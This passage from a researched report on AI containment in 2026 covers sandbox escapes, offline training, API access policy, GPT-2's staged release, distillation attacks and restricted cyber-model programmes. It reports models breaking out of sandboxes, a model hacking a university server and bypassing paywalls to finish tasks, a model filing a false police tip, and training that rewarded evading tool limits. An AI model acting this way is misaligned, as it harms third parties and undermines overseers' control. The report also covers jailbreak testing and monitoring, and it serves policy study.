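| OpenAI, July | A sandbox | The model exploited a software flaw |
| Anthropic, found in July and September | A simulated setting with no internet | Someone had left a live connection in place |
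| AI Security Institute, August | None | The testers had given it access |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An offline training environment | The model exploited a configuration mistake |

None of the computers involved was physically separated from outside networks. Where isolation existed, it relied on software and settings, and those failed. The incidents are therefore evidence about sandboxes and do not show that a model can get out of an air-gapped building, although they have made that sound more plausible to many people.

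An air gap would have prevented both of OpenAI's incidents and made the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular harmless. People can plug in a cable by mistake, but an inspector can check for a cable more easily than for one wrong setting among thousands. Closer supervision might have helped in the test at the AI Security Institute, but better isolation wouldn't have, because the testers wanted the model to be online.

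The incidents also provide no direct evidence that air gaps work, because none of these models was air-gapped. The case for air gaps still rests on physics and on long experience of guarding secrets from human attackers.

OpenAI drew a different lesson from the Hugging Face attack, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It added more layers. A sandbox now limits what the model may do, a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) separates the job from the physical computer, and controls at the edge of the network cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Each layer gives protection if another fails, but the layers consist largely of software and settings, so several could fail together if a model became good enough at finding flaws.

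### A stored copy of the web

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train its frontier models with no internet access. The models still learn to browse, but on a large collection of saved web pages. They search an index of the collection and open the saved copies. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* adds that the company uses simulated internet environments, which presumably stand in for sites that respond to what a visitor does.

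The agents keep most of their tools, including web browsers, environments for writing and running code, and computer-use tools, which let a model operate programs through the screen as a person would. All of these tools run without access to the live internet, and an agent may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

"No internet access" describes what the models may reach, but the computers still have some outside connections, which OpenAI kept to collect metrics, log activity and check users' identities. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes a more careful claim, that the company can always prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary model access to the real internet". This claim about controlling the connections is only as reliable as the barriers described above.

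The policy covers training and most testing, but not released products. OpenAI treats them differently because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that research settings differ from those in which customers use its models. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own behaviour and product controls after release.

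Offline training partly meets Tegmark's second prohibition. It limits what a model can do online only until the developer releases the model, and it does not limit what the model learns.

OpenAI describes the restriction as temporary. According to Engadget, it will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI has not explained what improvements that would require or named a test, threshold or date, and it will judge for itself whether the condition has been met. The list of safety documentation it published in September might eventually supply a standard. On 18 November the policy was still in force, and OpenAI repeated its reasons in almost the same words.

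### Anthropic's restriction on evaluations

Anthropic had announced its own restriction on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI, but detailed reports show that the two policies differed. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says that Anthropic cut off live access across its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its models. The company was still reviewing its training environments for similar behaviour. The New Indian Express's less detailed description, that Anthropic limited internet access for its newest models, leaves out this difference.

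Anthropic found a further set of incidents when it extended its review beyond hacking tests. In these cases Claude was doing an ordinary task, met an obstacle and worked around it when it should have stopped. One model hit an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. Others obtained public records that normally cost a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and knows of none that involved customer data.

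Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model was practising on randomly chosen web pages when it came to one about the case and filled in the tip form with an invented sighting. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam.

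The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Haiku's involvement also suggests that a rule limited to the newest and strongest models would miss some of the problem. Breaking out of a sandbox takes skill, but any model that can use a browser can submit a form. If the model had been using a saved copy of the page, the false tip would not have reached anyone.

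Anthropic says it will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It has dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline, and built tools to detect and block this kind of behaviour. In tests, the tools blocked every case the company had reported, but this is only a minimum requirement, since Anthropic already knew about those cases and the next incident may look different. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the company also plans to move the agents its own staff use onto central, isolated computers.

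Anthropic attributes part of the behaviour to its own training. It says some training environments had rewarded models for getting around the limits on their tools, and it is now repairing or removing those environments. If Anthropic is right, training a model offline addresses only part of the problem. A model can learn to work around obstacles just as well on a stored copy of the web, and it would keep doing so when customers connected it to the live web.

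### What offline training costs

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much money they had cost. Its most precise published figure is for monitoring, which it estimates requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored models use. If the total number of processors is fixed, the models therefore get about 100 out of every 120, or about 17 per cent less computing than without monitoring. OpenAI adds that the share varies a good deal between kinds of work.

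The pauses were expensive too. The second lasted 11 days from the escape to the restart. Based on Altman's estimate of what a gigawatt of computing costs, leaving a one-gigawatt site idle for that long would waste about $420 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because the machines could do other work in the meantime, including the attacks on OpenAI's own defences. OpenAI also says its new requirements slow the release of models, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet them. Its researchers can still work remotely, though, which a true air gap would prevent.

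### Whether the skills carry over

According to TechCrunch, whose report UNN relays, it is still unknown how well training models on a stored copy of the web will work compared with training them on the open internet.

Most of the skill should carry over, because choosing search terms, judging which source to trust and finding a fact in a long document are much the same on a saved page as on a live one. A stored web also has an advantage for RL, because its pages don't change. If the task is to find the price of a camera, the correct answer stays the same, so the software can grade every attempt against it.

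Other skills depend on how a website responds. On the live web, pages fail to load, sessions expire, forms reject addresses, and items sell out during checkout. Developers can simulate only the problems they think of, and a model that has practised mainly on saved pages may be worse at recovering from the others.

Caution may carry over to the live web less well than skill does. A model can submit any form or press any button in a stored web without affecting anyone, so it has no reason to learn to avoid careless actions unless the scoring penalises them. Anthropic's incidents suggest that this risk is real. Its models attacked real companies that they had taken for part of an exercise, and in another test a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. A model trained entirely in simulation might make such mistakes more often.

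A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the live web and one with the stored web, then comparing how many tasks each completes and how many unauthorised actions each takes on live websites. OpenAI can't train a frontier model with the live web without breaking its own rule. It could run the test with a smaller, less dangerous model, though the result might not hold for a stronger one.

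## What a public API allows, and the early attempts to withhold one

Offline training restrains a model only until its developer releases it. After that, the developer's control depends on the form of the release. Tegmark's third prohibition covers one form, an API that anyone can sign up for.

### What an API adds to a chat window

A chat window and an API can give access to the same model. In a chat window, a person types each question and reads each answer, which limits the speed of the exchange. An API removes that limit because the customer's software sends the questions and processes the answers.

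OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that the company's models were producing 4.5 billion words a day nine months after it first offered an API. Matching that would take about 234,000 people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. The scale an API allows matters most for harms that depend on volume, such as spam, where a sender can profit even if almost everyone ignores the message.

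An API also lets other companies build the model into their own products. More than 300 applications used GPT-3 by then, including a search service that used a broadcaster's news archive to answer questions. The model's developer sees requests from the application's account and may not know who typed them, which makes misuse harder to trace. A customer can also use the API to build an agent, or save millions of the model's answers to train another model.

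Withholding the API makes automation slower and easier to notice, but does not prevent it. A programmer can still write a script that types into a chat window.

### What the developer keeps

A developer that offers an API keeps the model's weights on its own servers, so it can log requests, refuse them and close accounts. It can also check customers' identities and set rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given time.

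In a submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) described using these powers against hackers working for several states, who had been using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt them. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own computers and OpenAI would never have seen them. But someone whose account is closed can open another under a false name, so how well revoking access works depends on the identity checks.

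*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set out the theory behind it. Structured access means letting people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without giving them enough information to build a modified version. It needs both use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining or copying the model. A developer that published the weights of a restricted model would have only use controls, and users could soon remove them.

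Shevlane argues that a developer can't allow harmless uses of a model while preventing harmful ones by publishing some parts and keeping others secret. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to get text from it. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

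An API allows finer distinctions between uses. OpenAI did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but it would probably accept one that answered only mathematics questions. To build one, a customer could add each user's question to a fixed prompt containing a few examples, in which the chatbot answered questions about triangles and declined one about an American election. GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. Because the whole prompt passed through OpenAI's servers, the company could in theory notice if the customer later dropped the restriction.

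### From internal use to open weights

Irene Solaiman, a researcher who had worked on the release of GPT-2, later arranged the options into six levels of openness in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The last column of the table below applies Tegmark's prohibition to each level.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Compatible with "no public API"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, beyond seeing what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher | Yes |
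| Gradual or staged | Use each version as it comes out | GPT-2 | Depends on what comes out |
| Hosted | Type inputs and read outputs on the developer's service | Midjourney | Yes, on a literal reading |
| API | Connect their own software to the model | GPT-3 | Only for approved customers |
| Downloadable | Run, study and change the weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data and code | BLOOM | No |

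Tegmark's entry doesn't mention model weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can set up a public API for it, so the prohibition would achieve little if it allowed developers to publish the weights.

Staged release fits awkwardly into this order because it is a timetable, and each stage can offer any kind of access. Solaiman also treats the choice between gated and public access separately. A developer can restrict a chat window, an API or a download to people it has approved. Restricting a download is the least effective, since any recipient can pass the files on. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before it published the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened.

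Tegmark's "no public API" rule is stricter than structured access. Under structured access, a developer can let anyone sign up, provided it sets rules, watches for violations and keeps the weights private. Tegmark's rule would forbid open sign-up. Even a public API, though, is considerably more restrictive than publishing the weights.

The main objection to all such restrictions is that they concentrate power. Solaiman points out that only a few rich companies can build these systems, and that the people the systems harm rarely work there. Outsiders also find it harder to audit a model they can't download. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could decide who gets access, instead of the developer. He adds that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. He compares this to handcuffs, which became more widely available without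 spreading the power to make arrests.

His second reply is right about collective control but undervalues the freedom researchers gain from having the weights. They can check a developer's claims without asking permission, and the developer can't punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a partial remedy, a neutral board that would decide who gets early access during a staged release.

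### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on the text of 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would publish a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It said it was concerned that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale, including fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords).

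In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and admitted it was unsure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the results, and hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. In May it adopted a formal policy of staged release and began sharing the larger versions with selected partners.

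| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model might help people produce deceptive text in bulk |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

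OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, then restated them.

Four institutions studied the models before the full release. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. In one group of readers, 72 per cent judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. OpenAI noted in August that a person had selected some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the figure partly reflects human selection. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had fine-tuned the model.

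The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and found that they could generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that extremists would find a model more useful than writing propaganda themselves.

Cornell also asked people to score the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said that the small last increase made it more inclined to publish. But this reasoning compares each version only with the one already public, so it can be used to justify a long series of small increases without ever considering the total. Here the total increase from the smallest of the three to the full model was 0.84 points,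 more than four times the last increase.

OpenAI hoped that software could detect the model's text, and built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. But if 100 articles in 10,000 came from GPT-2, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of those written by people, it would flag 95 GPT-2 articles and 495 human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

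### The replication

Two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models, tested how much protection the secrecy gave. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they built their own version of the full model after the August release. They started from the published code of Grover, a similar system made to study fake news, and changed it to train the way GPT-2 had. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages from links that Reddit users had recommended. Training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google supplied. On most test texts, the replica predicted words about as well as the original.

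The students published their weights. They argued that many others could do the same work, so withholding the model gave little protection, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. Their first argument was strong by then, as more than five groups with replicas had contacted OpenAI. But OpenAI reported in August that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Hugging Face had decided against doing so, and the makers of Grover had kept their largest versions private. The organisations able to release such a model had therefore held back voluntarily for about six months before this small team released one.

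OpenAI published the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Others had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

OpenAI's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" does not rule out misuse that went unnoticed. The evidence came from the smaller versions, since the full model had not been public until then. OpenAI also had no usage logs, because people ran the published weights on their own computers. It had to rely on signs such as online discussion of spam and phishing, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat.

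Shevlane does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI controlled which version people received but not what they did with it. Releasing smaller models was also a crude way to limit harm, because they were worse at everything, including useful tasks.

### The charge of exaggeration

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated its model's importance. According to IEEE Spectrum, some accused the company of deliberately overstating GPT-2's power in order to attract attention, and of breaking the field's custom of sharing code and trained models. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton wrote that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was "how *unremarkable* the technology is". The Next Web objected to headlines about an AI too dangerous to release, and thought an accurate headline would have said that OpenAI had improved a text generator. It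 did not fault the company for briefing selected journalists in advance, a normal practice that explained why so many reports appeared on the same day.

The announcement was more measured than the headlines. OpenAI said in it that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and produced reasonable text only about half the time even on familiar subjects. But OpenAI chose to lead with its fears, and it could have foreseen how the press would cover them.

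OpenAI replied that it was trying to set a norm. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the company insisted that this was an important experiment in handling high-stakes research. The announcement had compared AI with biotechnology and computer security, where researchers have long argued over what to publish. On this view, a mildly risky model was a good one to practise on, because a mistake would do little damage.

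Outsiders took both sides. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted on fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release but did not claim to settle the matter.

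If a developer raises the alarm over a model that turns out to be harmless, people may take the developer's next warning less seriously. OpenAI's reply doesn't mention this risk of the practice run. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, comparing the decision to a financial trade, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024, Willison notes, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

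### From a waiting list to open sign-up

For GPT-3, OpenAI instead announced an API in June 2020 and kept the weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reports that the API began as a free two-month private trial. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each product they built before it could go live. It asked how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and how the builder would deal with misuse.

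OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing its models. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research. The second was that the models were so large that only big companies could have run them. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse of an API, whereas it could never recall a published model. This third reason addresses the main weakness of the GPT-2 release.

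For the next 17 months, OpenAI did not open its API to the public, in line with what later became Tegmark's third prohibition. Commercial use still grew quickly. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 soon after the launch, according to *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), and put OpenAI's technology into its own programming tools. Its cloud service also began to offer GPT-3, at first only by invitation, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*.

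On 18 November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its API, so developers in supported countries could start at once. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better and a free filter for harmful content. The announcement also listed Codex, a model that turned ordinary language into programs, among other changes to the API. OpenAI was therefore offering both open sign-up and a coding model a year and a half before Tegmark's article.

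The safeguards only partly explain the timing. The announcement gave no figures on misuse and named no test the safeguards had passed. It banned adult content because the filter could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable material, which suggests the filter was still unfinished. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reports that the company did not reply when asked whether it would continue to review every project.

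Commercial pressure is the most likely other cause, though there is no direct evidence of how much it mattered. OpenAI had no customers to lose when it withheld GPT-2, but with GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on its platform, everyone on the waiting list was a potential customer, and each review took staff time. A year after opening the API, OpenAI released ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot of the kind it had considered especially prone to misuse.

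The same pressure discourages companies from publishing the weights, because they can't easily charge for a model that anyone can download. It therefore tends to push developers towards a public API, whether they would otherwise have kept the model private or released its weights. That would explain why so many of them offer one, and why the third prohibition is hard to keep even for a company that agrees with it.

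### Copying a model through its API

Shevlane warned in 2022 that a user could collect a model's answers and train a new model on them, a technique called distillation.

1. The copier prepares many tasks that call for the skill it wants, such as correcting faulty programs.
2. Its software sends each task to the stronger model through the API and saves the answer, often after asking the model to write out its reasoning.
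3. The copier discards bad answers, for example programs that fail a test.
4. It trains its own model on the remaining answers.

The copier needs a reasonably good model to start from, but it avoids much of the trial and error needed to discover good solutions. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the technique is legitimate in itself.

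In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
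| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

These are Anthropic's own claims, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. Its post does not reproduce those records, so outsiders can't check them. The post also includes no response from the companies it names. Anthropic competes with all three, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

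The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the copying helped. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models. To support this, it would have to compare a company's models with and without the copied answers, which the post does not do. The claim is least convincing for DeepSeek, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges.

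If the totals are right, rate limits are a poor defence. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 667 each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over two months that would be about 11 a day, fewer than a busy office worker might send. With a limit of ten requests a day per account, the 24,000 accounts could still have collected 16 million answers in 67 days. The limit would have hindered honest customers far more, since a programming agent can make hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

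The number of exchanges per account varied widely between campaigns. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which would mean an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each. A limit might have slowed that campaign, but a copier can respond by opening more accounts. Anthropic describes commercial resellers that replace each banned account with a new one. It says one of them ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers.

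Filtering single requests doesn't work either. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, and thousands of honest customers might ask the same. Copying is visible only across many accounts, when they send near-identical prompts at coordinated times or share a payment method. Anthropic has built tools to find such groups, and now checks identities more strictly for student, security researcher and start-up accounts, the types copiers used most.

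Anthropic could at least see what was happening from the logs. It says it discovered MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the companies had already evaded one restriction on access. Closing the public API would be a stronger barrier, because nobody could hide 24,000 false accounts among a few hundred customers whom the developer had met. The programmes that give selected users the strongest models of 2026 have this advantage. But an approved customer could still save the model's answers, and several thousand requests a day from one large business would not look unusual.

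## Models released only to selected users in 2026

OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 API in 2021, but in 2026 developers again limited access, this time by offering the models that are best at hacking only to customers they had vetted. They call this restricted release, and it can apply to a whole model or only to its most dangerous functions.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

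Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It offered access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that AI models can now find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers, some of them less careful, will soon have models as good. If defenders got the model first, they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

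Most of the eleven outside launch partners were large technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The others included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Members reach the model through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud services, so they can build it into their own tools as any API customer could. If Tegmark's third prohibition is read as a ban on open sign-up, it would allow this access.

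Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for such work, but in October it enlarged its own Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members into it. Security teams apply to that program for one of three levels of access.

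Anthropic made wider release depend on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky Opus model, but gave no test or number for deciding when they were good enough.

### The results on a simulated network attack

Most of the published evidence about Mythos Preview's hacking skill comes from Anthropic, so tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are a valuable outside check. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where the attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

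The institute later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better. If both versions had a 45 per cent chance of finishing, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on equipment that controls industrial processes, gives better evidence of improvement. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did because it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers.

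Both simulations are easier than a real attack because the attacker starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The tests may understate the danger because the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model was still making progress. At Glasswing's prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 (all input) and $12,500 (all output), and a criminal gang could afford to spend more.

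Other models soon reached a similar level. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts in the institute's tests. OpenAI reports 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 7 of 10 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's figure for Sol is right, within months a model on general sale was about as good at this, safeguards aside, as the one Anthropic was withholding.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

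On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had "yet to develop" and which, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. The two statements from June are hard to reconcile, even though Anthropic had been working on the safeguards since the spring.

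Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber classifiers and went first to the Glasswing members. Anthropic also planned a programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cyber ones. The company can therefore give different customers different functions without training a model for each.

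The drawback is that only the classifiers keep Fable 5 customers from using the system's full hacking skill, so a classifier failure could expose it to any of them. Under Glasswing, an attacker first needed access to an approved account.

Anthropic's main evidence that its safeguards work is a bug bounty, in which it invited outsiders to look for weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request. This is reassuring but doesn't rule one out. Even if testers found one every 333 hours on average, there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The outside check by the UK institute was less favourable. Anthropic says the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic also says that it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks,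 and that it aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

Anthropic keeps all requests and answers on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers, to catch attacks that are visible only across many requests. For businesses that insist their suppliers keep no records, Anthropic is preparing a system that monitors records the customers store themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

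At first, users could not see Fable 5's safeguard on frontier language-model development. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model would become less effective at such work without notice. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It withdrew the hidden version within 48 hours and switched such requests visibly to Opus 4.8. A hidden limit is harder to evade because the user doesn't know what triggered it. But a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard has limited it, even on work the safeguard was not meant to affect.

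Anthropic released the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which models had to rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them. Opus 5.5, a public model, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards disabled, more than the 78.3 per cent that Anthropic reports for the restricted Mythos 5.1. So the strongest hacking skills are no longer confined to a separate line of models. Anthropic's restrictions increasingly apply to the removal of safeguards, and its verification programme offers reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Mythos.

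Business customers outside that programme can use Mythos 5.2 only through a product called Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws, watches for new ones as the code changes, and records whether someone has fixed them. This access is narrower than an API because Anthropic decides what task the model does and the customer receives the results.

### OpenAI's access tiers

In February 2026 OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let people with a verified identity and a legitimate security purpose use the company's models with fewer refusals. In May OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a larger initiative for defenders, but very few of them received the initiative's first specialised models. CyberMaterial reports that in June only about 30 partners could use an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws.

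In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daybreak Blue gives users general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with guardrails adapted to defensive work such as investigating incidents and managing known flaws. Daybreak Red is for approved specialists who need to attack systems to test them. It offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, at first only to a group of trusted partners.

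The tiers differ greatly in what they permit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports the results of a test that used requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login.

| Version | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as sold to the public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
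| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Approval for Daybreak Blue changed almost nothing on this kind of work. Its benefit must come from routine defensive tasks, which the test did not cover. A defender who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable needs Daybreak Red.

OpenAI released a stronger specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, all approved Daybreak Red customers were to get it over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them. The older model reached a wider group as its successor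 arrived, much as in the staged release of GPT-2, except that access is still limited to customers OpenAI has approved.

OpenAI also tightened the conditions for access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop and TechCrunch, describes stricter identity and account checks, more monitoring, and more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI when a request involves high-risk activity.

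### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to decide what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to hacking on a large scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, given tools, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a Critical model also needs them during development because it could do damage from inside the company.

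In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, its next general-purpose model. It had rated every earlier model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In early September it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users and API customers.

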